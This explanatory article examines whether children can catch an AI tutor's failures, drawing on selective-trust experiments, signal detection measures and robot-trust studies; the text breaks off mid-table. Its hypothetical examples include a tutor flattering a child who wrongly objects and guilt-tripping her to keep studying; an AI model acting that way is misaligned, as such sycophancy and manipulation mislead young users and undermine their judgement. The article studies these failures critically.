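# Can Children Oversee AI Tutors? What Developmental Psychology Predicts

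## What does it mean for a child to oversee an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is a program that uses a language model to explain things, ask questions and give feedback in conversation with a learner. Many children now use such programs for schoolwork, often on their own devices and with no adult reading along. When a tutor goes wrong, the child is the first person who could notice and sometimes the only one. Developmental psychologists have long studied how children decide whom to believe, and more recently how they treat robots and voice assistants. Experiments with chatbots and AI tutors are newer, so any estimate of how well a child can catch a failing tutor rests partly on measurement and partly on predictions from how children deal with people.

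Suppose Maya, who is ten, is doing her homework in her bedroom. Her worksheet asks for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15, and she types the question into an AI tutor on her tablet. The reply is friendly and clear. According to the tutor, whatever you do to the bottom of a fraction, you must also do to the top, so if you take 5 away from 15 to get 10, you must also take 5 away from 9, and A is 4. Maya has heard the rule about the top and bottom from her teacher many times. She writes down 4 and goes on to the next question.

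The correct answer is 6. Multiplying or dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number keeps its value, but subtracting the same number from both does not, which is why 9/15 is a little more than a half and 4/10 is a little less. On Thursday Maya's teacher will see a 4 on the worksheet and take it for Maya's own mistake, because only Maya saw the tutor's explanation.

### Tutors, and the two ways they adapt

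According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a skilled human tutor finds the gaps in a pupil's understanding, gives feedback on them, prompts the pupil to respond actively, and adapts to those responses. Developers try to build AI tutors that do the same through a chat window. Some products, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, are made for tutoring, but a general chatbot like ChatGPT also becomes a tutor when a child asks it to explain fractions.

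*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI. Of those users, 74% use it for schoolwork (about six in ten of all children that age), and 64% use it on their own device. European teenagers interviewed for EU Kids Online (2026) compared ChatGPT to an "anytime, anywhere teacher". Some parents don't know that their children use AI. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune (2026), 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, but 51% of parents thought their teenager did.

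An adaptive tutor changes its behaviour in response to the learner's answers, ratings or use, and it can do so on two very different timescales. Carnegie Mellon University's *Adapting the Digital Tutor* describes a scheme by Vincent Aleven and Ken Koedinger that separates them. In the "step loop" the tutor helps within a problem, and in the "task loop" it picks the next problem. Both run while the child is working. If Maya gets three fraction questions wrong in a row, the tutor gives her an easier one. The system in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts in this way, combining a chatbot with an algorithm that learns from results which practice problem to set next.

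The "design loop" is slower. Designers use data about learners to build a new version of the tutor for everyone who uses that version. With language models, this can mean further training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out. Even after they opt out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can make the entire conversation available for training. The rules differ by product. OpenAI does not by default train on data from businesses that build on its models, which would cover many school tutors. Google has said it will not train its models on the activity of under-13s who use its Gemini chatbot, as Tom's Guide's *Google's Gemini AI will soon be accessible to kids under 13* reported. Whether Maya's reaction to the fraction explanation is ever used to train a later model depends on which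 program she used and whose account she used it through.

### How a child becomes an overseer

An overseer is anyone whose judgement other people rely on to notice and correct a system's failures, whether or not the overseer knows it. A child does this most directly by accepting or rejecting an answer. Maya could have refused to write down the 4. She could also have reported the problem by showing the screen to her father or pressing a button in the app. She also supplies ratings and usage data that developers may learn from, and she can do so without intending to, by coming back the next day or giving up halfway through. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% of children knew that chatbots might train on what they type, so a good many children supply this data without knowing that developers may learn from it.

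None of this would count as professional oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate" activity, for which an organisation must pick people, train them and give them a place in its structure, and nobody picked or trained Maya. But the same framework allows one person to be a "user" and an "overseer" at once, and its layers of oversight fit her case rather well. Rejecting a wrong answer belongs to the real-time layer, where someone stops a single bad output before it does harm. Reports and ratings feed the systemic layer, where developers look across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. A child has no part in the compliance layer above these, where officials enforce rules and contracts.

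Children fall into the role of overseer, but nobody argues that they should carry it alone. Google tells parents that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact and asks them to teach their children to double-check it. Common Sense Media's reviewers go further in *Gemini Under 13*, recommending that younger children use the product "always with direct supervision". Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, and a ten-year-old alone with a tablet is a nearly perfect example.

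*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Seventeen expert tutors read every message the model drafted and could edit or replace it before a pupil saw it. They approved about three quarters of the messages with little or no editing, and when they did step in, they mostly adjusted the pacing or tone. Maya, by contrast, is the only person available to check the tutor's messages when she uses it in her bedroom.

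### Three failures to detect

A factual error is the plainest failure. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, counts wrong calculations and flawed definitions under this heading, and also the misjudging of a pupil's work, where the tutor marks a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. *Example: the tutor explains that A is 4.*

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of accuracy. For example, the tutor correctly gives 6, Maya objects that she got 4, and the tutor congratulates her on spotting the supposed mistake. Google's advice to parents mentions a mild form, responses that seem "overly encouraging or supportive".

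Manipulation is steering a person's beliefs or actions by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. *Example: Maya types that she is finished for today, and the reply tells her that the tutor will be sad and that real mathematicians never stop here.*

Children need different kinds of knowledge to catch an AI tutor's errors, flattery and manipulation. They can check an answer about fractions in a textbook, but a textbook will not help much when the tutor gushes over a dull essay. The praise may contain no checkable claim, and the child has every reason to enjoy it. Manipulation can consist entirely of true sentences, so a child who checked every fact could still miss it.

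Some errors also leave no visible sign on the screen. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) examined nearly 21,000 pupil responses from the Eedi maths platform and identified the 343 in which a pupil reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Almost a third of these were answers to Maya's question, A/10 = 9/15, where some pupils subtract 3 from 9 and get 6 by luck. AI models that assess such work often judge it sound. The pupil then sees the answer marked correct and has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

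### Four steps, each of which can fail

Suppose the tutor has produced an error that a child could in principle catch. Four things then have to happen in order.

1. **The child has something to compare the answer with.** This might be a fact she already knows, a worked example in a textbook or a second source. Gaube and colleagues call the equivalent for professionals "information availability", and their overseers have system logs, alerts and confidence estimates. Maya has whatever she knows about fractions. The trouble is that she opened the tutor because that knowledge had run out, so this step is weakest when the topic is new, which is also when she most wants help.

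2. **She notices the mismatch.** A pupil can know perfectly well that four tenths is less than a half and never hold that fact up against the reply. Good prose makes this worse. Language models can produce fluent answers that are wrong, and *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the worry that learners take fluency as a sign of correctness. Only 51% of the children in the Common Sense Media survey had heard from school how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

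3. **She blames the tutor and not herself.** A radiologist who disagrees with a scan-reading program has professional standing to back her own view. A child who came for help expects to be the one who is wrong. Maya may see that something doesn't fit and conclude that she has misunderstood halves. In the same survey just 35% of children rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. That is a blunt question, since current models do catch many falsehoods, but a child who thinks the tutor simply knows will resolve a conflict in its favour.

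4. **She acts.** She can refuse the answer, ask again, tell someone or press a button. Among children who had seen a chatbot produce something that they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not. The question concerned unsuitable content, which is more alarming than a bad fraction. My guess would be too strong a word for it, but there is little reason to expect children to report wrong sums more often.

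A child must get through all four steps to act on an error, so the chances of passing each one multiply. If she passed each step seven times in ten, having passed the one before, she would act on only about 24% of the tutor's errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A remedy aimed at one step also may not help a child who fails at another. For example, a large red "report a mistake" button doesn't help Maya, because she doesn't know the tutor made a mistake.

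### Hits, false alarms and d′

A child can catch every error an AI tutor makes by objecting to everything it says, so the number of errors she catches is a poor measure of her oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, a type of task with standard measures that address this problem. The child scores a hit when she calls a wrong answer wrong, and a false alarm when she calls a right answer wrong. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones.

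Here are four invented children. Each has judged the same 40 explanations from a tutor, 20 of them wrong and 20 right.

| Child | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Bea rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Chloe objects when she has doubts | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.7 |
| Dev objects only when he is sure | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1.6 |

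To get d′, convert each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, and subtract: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). Chloe's hit rate of 80% converts to 0.84 and her false-alarm rate of 20% to −0.84, and the difference is 1.68. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the idea behind the formula. Wrong answers and right answers each produce a spread of impressions in the judge's mind, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two spreads. At zero they lie on top of each other. (Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z value, so analysts nudge them slightly inwards. For Amir and for Bea the two nudged rates are equal and cancel out.)

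Bea looks more vigilant than Amir because she catches every error, but she does so by objecting to all 40 explanations, including the 20 good ones. Her objections therefore can't help her father, or a developer who sees a thumbs down on everything, tell which explanations are wrong. Amir, who believes every explanation, judges just as many correctly as she does.

Chloe and Dev tell right explanations from wrong ones about equally well, but Dev wants more evidence before he speaks up. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction for people who take advice from AI, separating a general tendency to accept or reject advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. The distinction matters for judging any attempt to help. A lesson on how AI makes mistakes may turn children from Devs into Chloes, or from Amirs into Beas. Either change raises hits without making the children better at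 telling a wrong explanation from a right one.

Real tutoring is also harder to oversee than the table suggests, because errors are rarer. The LearnLM Team counted five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages. That count covers only errors in messages that the supervising tutors had changed, and the model had been given the correct answer and an account of the pupil's misconception, so Maya's tutor may well do worse. Even so, if Chloe reviewed those 3,617 messages at the rates in the table, she would catch four of the five errors and object to about 720 sound messages. Software has the same problem. The best model that Imran and Bulathwela tested caught 84% of the cases where faulty reasoning had led to a right answer, but at the rate such cases occur in real classwork, it would still raise about four false alarms for each one it caught.

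## How do children decide which people to believe?

A child who cannot immediately check a claim can still judge the informant, the person making it. Children believe some informants more than others because of signs such as past accuracy, and psychologists call this selective trust. Most of the experiments involve children aged three to six and the names of objects. Names are suitable because nobody can work out what an object is called by looking at it, so the child has to rely on an informant. The informants below are people, or puppets standing in for people. Researchers have since run similar tests with robots, but the results with people are the baseline.

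### The standard experiment

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two informants, one who named objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. Both then offered names for objects that were new to the children. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, used a filmed version. A man shows a brush to two women, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt, and asks each to name it. One says it is a brush and the other says it is a plate. The same woman then names a spoon, a bottle and a doll correctly, while the other gets them wrong. Finally, the man brings out a plastic toilet flapper, which few preschoolers can name. One woman calls it a "fep" and the other calls it a "riff".

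The experimenter puts three kinds of question to the child:

- **Judgment:** which woman was not very good at answering?
- **Ask:** which woman would you like to ask about this new object?
- **Endorse:** now that you have heard them both, is it a fep or a riff?

In the 2004 study, children who could consistently say which informant had been right or wrong went on to believe the right one about new objects, while the others chose more or less at random. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers and found that four-year-olds asked and believed the accurate speaker, while three-year-olds did not. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted she didn't. Children also extended their trust from names to other matters, such as what an unfamiliar object is for. Corriveau and Harris (2009)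 found that children as young as three still favoured the accurate informant up to a week later.

The experimenters made the errors almost impossible to miss, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds for a child who has to oversee a tutor. Every child in the study knows what a spoon is and hears four answers in a row that she can check herself. Maya could test her tutor in the same way only by asking it things she already knows, but she opened it to get help with new material.

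### How finely do children keep count?

People are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each woman made mistakes. They tested 41 children in one experiment and 57 in another. The table shows how often children accepted the new name from the more accurate woman. Guessing would produce 50%.

| How often the two women were right | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
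|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds did better than chance only when one of the women had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues infer that they follow a simple rule of trusting a person only until her first mistake. They can't use this rule to choose between two women who have both made mistakes. When asked which woman was not very good, some children, mostly three-year-olds, objected that neither was very good.

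Four-year-olds seem to track how often each person is right. Their preference for the more accurate of two women weakened as the women's records grew closer. When one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the children no longer favored the more accurate woman when deciding whom to ask (53%).

It is less clear whether four-year-olds count an informant's errors or track the proportion of her answers that are wrong. Each woman named exactly four familiar objects, so the two methods gave the same result. Pasquini and colleagues suggest testing which method children use by comparing an informant who is right four times out of eight with one who is wrong four times out of four. Both make four errors, so only a child who tracks proportions will prefer the one who was right half the time.

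When a child uses a source every day, it matters a good deal whether the child counts its errors or judges what proportion of its answers are wrong. Suppose a tutor answers 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, and a classmate answers four and gets three wrong. A child who counts errors should prefer the classmate. Calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a source is, requires judging proportions, and Pasquini and colleagues think older children may learn to do this.

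Even then, the child would need to track accuracy much more precisely than the children in the table did. The smallest difference four-year-olds detected was between a woman who was right three times in four and one who was right once in four. A model that made ten times as many errors as the one in the LearnLM Team's trial would still be right about 99% of the time, and a child could use either model for weeks without seeing enough errors to tell which she had.

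### When the accurate person is not the nice one

Two reviews have pooled experiments of this kind. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six. Children trusted knowledgeable informants over less knowledgeable ones, and they also favored informants with attractive social qualities. Both effects were medium to large. When one person knew more and the other was more appealing, three-year-olds showed no preference for the one who knew more, while children aged four to six consistently trusted the more knowledgeable person.

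*How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning, covering 6,525 children. When informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children accepted the better informant's word 67% of the time. This rose to 77% when she also had some other advantage, such as a familiar accent or membership of the child's own group, and fell to 55% when the other informant had that advantage. The last figure comes from only 18 groups of children, and the advantages varied widely, including age, accent, niceness and the backing of a majority. Still, the order of the three figures is what we would expect if children add up everything in a person's favour.

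Children believed the more accurate informant only 67% of the time, even though in many of these experiments they had seen, just a few minutes earlier, one informant be right every time and the other be wrong every time.

The reviews disagree about the effect of age. Tong and colleagues found that four-year-olds endorsed knowledgeable informants more than three-year-olds did. Sobel and Finiasz, who included toddlers and treated age as a continuous scale, found almost no change in endorsement between the ages of about two and six, but found that children got better at choosing whom to ask and judging who was good at answering. They suggest that children use good information early but only later think about who is worth consulting. A child overseeing an AI tutor needs that later skill, because she has to decide whether to consult the tutor again as well as whether to accept its current answer.

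A tutor that is friendly and usually right combines the two traits that together earned the most trust from children in the pooled data. But they may also trust it when it makes one of its rare errors. Children over four do put accuracy ahead of friendliness, but they did so in experiments where they had seen the errors and recognized them as errors.

### Confident and wrong

Language models can sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, so it matters how children weigh a speaker's confidence against her past accuracy. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested this with 96 four- and five-year-olds in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*. Half of the children first watched two women talk about familiar animals. One was always right but sounded unsure, shrugging and saying "I guess" before saying that whales live in the water. The other confidently raised a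 finger and announced that whales live in the ground. Both women then made conflicting claims about animals that few children know, such as the pygmy sloth, each in the same manner as before.

Children who had not seen the women's records sided with the confident woman 59% of the time, compared with 40% for children who had. Most of that shift came from the older half of the group. Children over about five years and two months followed the confident woman on 32% of trials, while younger children followed her on 49%, which is no different from guessing. Forgetting doesn't explain the younger children's result, because most of them could say afterwards which woman had been right but still didn't rely on that when deciding whom to believe.

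Children find it harder to notice when someone's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an experiment by Tenney and colleagues (2011) in which two witnesses to an accident each got one fact right and one wrong. One witness was confident about both facts, while the other was confident about the fact she had right and hesitant about the one she had wrong. Both then made new statements with full confidence. Adults believed the witness who had hesitated when she was wrong, but five- and six-year-olds believed the one who had been confident throughout.

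Adults who had to do a second mental task at the same time made the same choice as the children. So even adults don't always use this skill, and a pupil concentrating on fractions is already doing a second mental task.

Detail also makes a speaker more convincing to children, and in this case the evidence includes children of Maya's age. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) tested 225 French children aged about 4 to 11 with made-up words. One puppet said only things that had to be true, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which the children could not check. Of 114 children, 98 picked the second puppet as the better explainer, and the children then preferred its names for unfamiliar objects. In a further experiment, 159 children heard one speaker say that dibleurs are birds and another say that they are birds with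 a very long yellow beak. The children tended to think the second speaker knew more.

Children have good reason to trust someone who gives more detail. People who can say a lot about a subject usually know something about it, and bluffing in detail is riskier because a detailed claim can be wrong in more ways. The children also stopped trusting the informative puppet when it said things they knew were wrong, such as that a bird is a shoe. But detail is good evidence of knowledge only when it is hard to fake, and a language model can produce a full, orderly explanation of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one. If children judge an AI tutor the same way, a long explanation will raise their trust even though it is little evidence that the answer is right.

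### One adult, and nobody to contradict her

In the standard experiment, somebody always contradicts the inaccurate informant. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) tested three-year-olds with a single adult, who told them that a sticker was in one place when it was in another. All the children looked in the wrong place at first, which was reasonable, but they kept believing her. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note in *The Development of Selective Trust* that children in this experiment still followed her word after eight rounds. Other three-year-olds, who instead saw her silently place an arrow on the wrong spot, quickly learned to look in the opposite place.

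Jaswal and colleagues conclude that young children have a bias towards believing what people tell them, beyond a general trust in people. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers another explanation for the arrow result. The children may have still trusted the experimenter and decided that they had misunderstood her signal. It is much easier to suppose that an arrow means "not here" than to suppose that of a plain English sentence. If so, the children in both groups trusted the adult, which gives little reason to think they were more vigilant.

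The bias is useful most of the time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, Jaswal gives the example of a child who correctly accepts that an eel is a fish although it looks like a snake. But the bias misleads children when the adult is mistaken. *Can't stop believing* (2014) found that the children who consistently took an adult's word over what they had seen also had more trouble holding back an automatic response in other tasks. Disbelief seems to take an effort that some young children can't yet make.

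Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) found that most four-year-olds ignored even a reliable informant when she contradicted what they had seen. This helps protect children from false claims, but only when the truth is something they can see for themselves.

Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu (2014) ran the experiments closest to Maya's situation, reported in *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*. They showed 182 three- and four-year-olds an informant who made errors, then let her name new objects with nobody there to disagree. The children systematically accepted what she said. In a third experiment, a second person with no track record was present. When both people offered a name, children believed the newcomer over the one who had been wrong. But when the newcomer would offer a name only if asked, children accepted the inaccurate informant's answer without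 asking the newcomer.

This last result matters because a child at home often has other sources but has to seek them out. Maya has a textbook in her bag and a father downstairs, but to check 9/15 with either, she would have to open the book or go and ask him, when the tutor has already given her an answer.

Some evidence conflicts with this. Sobel and Finiasz included the experiments by Vanderbilt and colleagues in their review and found that, across all the studies, children could be selective with one informant as well as with two. Two- and three-year-olds did somewhat better with one. The review has plenty of data on what children accept from a lone informant, but it includes only four groups of children who were asked whether they would consult her again.

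Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, found that accurate information made older children more likely to go with a stranger. An experimenter whom the children did not know walked into a kindergarten room in Beijing, named the child's parents and invited the child out to a car to fetch a present. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% went with her if she got the names right, and only one child went if she got them wrong. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% went when the names were right and 57% when they were wrong, which was not a significant difference.

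So children of five or six can refuse a lone adult because of her errors. But these children had two kinds of help that Maya lacked. They knew their own parents' names for certain, and nearly all of those who refused had learned not to leave with strangers. In the same experiment, two correct names were enough to persuade almost half of the older children to leave with the adult.

Children can also accept a claim without believing it. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an experimenter's surprising claim and found that it was false. Between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the kind of experimenter, still endorsed it afterwards. *Why Children Are Not Always Epistemically Vigilant* argues that children sometimes go along with a poor informant for social reasons, such as getting on with her. A child who privately doubts a tutor but politely carries on may avoid being misled herself,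 but she gives no sign of a problem to anyone relying on her to report errors.

A tutor should resemble the lone adult more than the pair of women in the film, because only one voice answers when Maya types a question. There is also a statistical reason. In the two-person test, a child inclined to believe everybody must still reject one of the two names, so her general readiness to believe cancels out. With a single informant, that readiness can affect her answer because she can say yes without rejecting anyone.

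The measure of sensitivity from the previous section, d′, shows how much this could matter. For a choice between two options, d′ is roughly √2 times the z value of the proportion correct, so Sobel and Finiasz's 67% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.7 for the invented Chloe. A child with a d′ of 0.6 who faced one tutor, and was trusting enough to object to only one right answer in twenty, would catch about 15% of the wrong ones. These figures are only illustrative, because the 67% comes from preschoolers learning words and nobody has measured Maya. But any child who tends to say yes can score respectably in a two-person test and still let most of a single tutor's errors through.

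### Inference or rules of thumb?

Psychologists disagree about how children pick the better informant. Some think children reason about what people know, while others think they follow a few quick rules that happen to give sensible answers in most experiments.

Some evidence suggests that children reason about whom to believe. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, preschoolers heard an adult recommend one block for setting off a machine and then saw evidence for a different block. They considered both the adult's confidence and the strength of the evidence. When the other block worked every time, most children chose it over the one she had recommended. They also trusted her less afterwards.

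In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) reversed the order of the standard experiment. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two women disagree about which of two objects was a "Mido", and only later learned that one of the women misnamed ordinary things. When the experimenter asked again, 69% chose the object that the reliable woman had picked. More than half of those children explained their choice by saying, in effect, that she was better at naming things. The rival theory that children learn more from accurate speakers merely because they pay more attention to them can't explain this result, because the children heard the new word before they had any reason to attend to one woman more than the other.

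An ideal reasoner would forgive an occasional error from a source that is usually right. Suppose a child thinks that a new source is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right half the time). Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the source is good by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Each error multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. After ten correct answers and one error, the odds are 1.9¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 61 to 1 in favour of a good source, yet a child following the three-year-olds' one-error rule would give up on it. *Modeling Epistemic Trust* takes a similar formal approach to children's choices.

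Only answers that the child can check should change the odds. If she counts an unchecked answer as correct because nobody objected, each hidden error increases her trust in the tutor, multiplying the odds by 1.9 when it should multiply them by 0.1.

Some evidence that children rely on quick rules comes from the children who followed a bad informant for eight rounds. Hermes and colleagues also cite experiments in which three- to five-year-olds preferred to learn words from a strong person over a weak one, or from an attractive person over an unattractive one. Reasoning about knowledge would not explain these choices, because strength and attractiveness are unrelated to how many words a person knows.

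Hermes and colleagues propose that children use both quick, automatic processes and slower reasoning. The quick processes produce a default answer, which slower reasoning sometimes overrides. One of the two main defaults is the "general-trust" rule, which is to believe what people say and applies mainly when there is one informant. The other is the "trust-the-better" rule, which applies when there are several informants and is to believe whoever has done better in any area. Slower reasoning requires mental effort and some knowledge of the subject, and children are most likely to use it when the defaults give no clear answer.

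In one experiment they describe, children met a strong person and a weak person and had to say who would know the names of new objects. They chose the strong one. The same children then met a strong person and a knowledgeable person. Neither was better overall, so the children could not just trust the better person, and they matched each person to the right kind of problem. This is hard to explain if reasoning simply replaces rules as children grow up, since the same children used both within one study. Sobel and Finiasz also argue that self-control can't explain everything, because it improves a great deal in early childhood while endorsement in their data hardly changes.

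If children reason about knowledge, they will put a lot of trust in a decent AI tutor, which is fluent, friendly and mostly right, and they will mostly be right to do so. Their trust should fall selectively when they catch errors. A pupil who finds that the tutor is bad at fractions should go on using it for spelling, but she should also reconsider what it told her about fractions last week, as the five-year-olds did with the Mido.

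If children rely on quick rules, they will also trust the tutor, but for worse reasons. When the tutor is the only speaker, the child applies the general-trust rule, and since nobody contradicts the tutor, nothing prompts her to think harder. If she likes the tutor's stories, she should also be more willing to trust its arithmetic. She should be less vigilant when she is tired, so she may catch an error on Saturday morning but miss the same one late on a school night.

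These predictions about tutors come from experiments with people, and applying them to Maya also means extrapolating across several years of age. The defaults may well still apply to her. Hermes and colleagues expect older children and even adults to rely on them when they are short of time, attention or knowledge, much as the distracted adults in Tenney's experiment relied on confidence. For the error Maya met, it makes little difference which theory is right, because she didn't notice anything wrong with the answer and so had no evidence to reason from. She also had no second answer to make her stop and think.

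The theories differ about what would help a child judge a tutor's answers. If she reasons about whom to believe, she needs evidence, such as a record of how often the tutor has been wrong about fractions. If she trusts by default, she may read that record, agree with it and still believe the next answer. A second answer on the screen that disagrees with the first would help her more.

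## Do children treat robots and chatbots as they treat people?

In the studies described so far, the informants were people, or puppets standing in for people. If children treat a talking machine the same way, Maya will tend to believe her AI tutor for the same reasons she believes a friendly adult. But she may also think of it as something like a calculator, which has no feelings to hurt and either works or doesn't. Psychologists have studied this question mainly by showing small robots to preschoolers. The evidence on chatbots and children of Maya's age comes mostly from surveys and interviews, along with a workshop in which pupils built their own chatbots.

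### The naming test with a machine

Researchers can easily run the standard experiment with robots. The Psychologist describes a version in which two robots that differ only in colour replace the two women.

Experiments with a single informant more closely resemble a child's situation with an AI tutor. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child watched either a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. Older children distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate human about equally, but younger children trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate human. In Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, Li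 attributes this selectivity to children's growing understanding of what makes a source reliable.

In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, on average just over four years old, to a voice assistant, a robot or a person, who was either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones. They generally trusted people, including those who had just got familiar names wrong.

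The results with people match Vanderbilt and colleagues' finding that preschoolers accept a lone adult's word even after she has made errors. These two studies also show that young children are less forgiving of a machine. Perhaps a child gains something by going along with an adult, such as getting on with her, but nothing by going along with a device. Or the child may assume that an adult who calls a ball a shoe has some reason for it, but that a device that does so is broken. Either way, a four-year-old might give up on an AI tutor that makes mistakes sooner than on a babysitter who makes the same mistakes. This prediction covers only errors as obvious as calling a ball a shoe.

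### A robot against a person

Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, asked children to choose between a competent robot and an incompetent human. Over Zoom, three- and five-year-olds watched a video of a young woman beside Nao, a small robot with a head, arms and legs. Nao named familiar objects correctly, while the woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog. Both then gave nonsense names to objects the children didn't know, such as the top of a turkey baster. The five-year-olds were much more likely to accept Nao's names than the woman's, but the three-year-olds showed no preference.

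The researchers repeated the experiment with new children and Cozmo, a robot shaped like a small truck, and got similar results. They also asked the children whether robots have organs or gears inside. The three-year-olds chose some of each, while the five-year-olds mostly chose gears, so the older children knew they were siding with a machine against a person.

The three-year-olds may have noticed who was right without acting on it. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a study of informants that didn't speak, found that three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human. Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that three-year-olds showed no preference between two people when one knew more and the other was more appealing. Being human may count as an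 appealing quality at that age.

Children sometimes favour a machine over a person, though. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed videos of a human and a robot to 111 children aged three to six. The children preferred whichever one had been reliable, but when both had been reliable they leaned towards the robot. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that both children and adults trusted a voice assistant more than a person. The robot's novelty could explain some of the preference for it, but novelty is a weaker explanation for voice assistants, which many families own.

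Most of these experiments used videos, but in *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), preschool and school-age children played in person with a human or a robot. The study followed how the children gained, lost and regained trust in their partner. Overall, the results did not differ substantially between human and robot partners.

### A mind, a heart or only a body

Children's beliefs about a robot's abilities also affect whether they want to learn from it. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with 287 children aged six to nine. The researchers showed the children four Nao robots that differed only in colour and described each one differently. They said that one could understand things with its mind, remember and make choices; another could feel love and know what is nice and what is mean; a third could get hungry, tired or sick;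 and the fourth could do none of these things.

In the first study, children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The robot with a mind averaged 2.25, the one with a heart 2.07, the one with a body 1.86 and the one with nothing 1.27. Children under eight did not clearly prefer the robot with a mind to the one with a body, which could only get hungry, but older children did. When children in the last study had to choose which robot to trust, they trusted the one with a mind over the one with a heart about facts, but not in a social situation.

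By about eight, then, children can distinguish a knowledgeable machine from a kind one, at least when an adult has told them which is which. Nobody has described Maya's tutor to her in this way. It remembers what she said a minute ago and also tells her it is glad she asked, so she sees signs of both a mind and a heart in the same machine. A child who would rightly choose the "mind" robot for facts can't make that choice with a single tutor.

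### When a reliable partner starts making mistakes

In the standard experiment, an informant is usually reliable or unreliable from the start. A child who uses a tutor is more likely to see it answer correctly for a while and then make mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) reproduced this pattern in a word game with 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults.

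Each player had a partner on video, either a woman called Anne or the robot Nao. In each of eight rounds, the player saw a strange object and three made-up names. The partner suggested one ("I think it is a lorp"), the player chose, and a bell or a buzzer announced whether the choice was right. The player then learned whether the partner had been right. The partner's suggestions were right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong suggestion, the partner did one of three things, depending on the group:

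- admitted it ("oops I made a mistake");
- admitted it and added "I am so sorry";
- pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

The table shows how many players chose the name their partner suggested. The ranges cover the different partners and reactions. Guessing would produce 33%.

| Round | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before any feedback | 61–62% | 80–82% |
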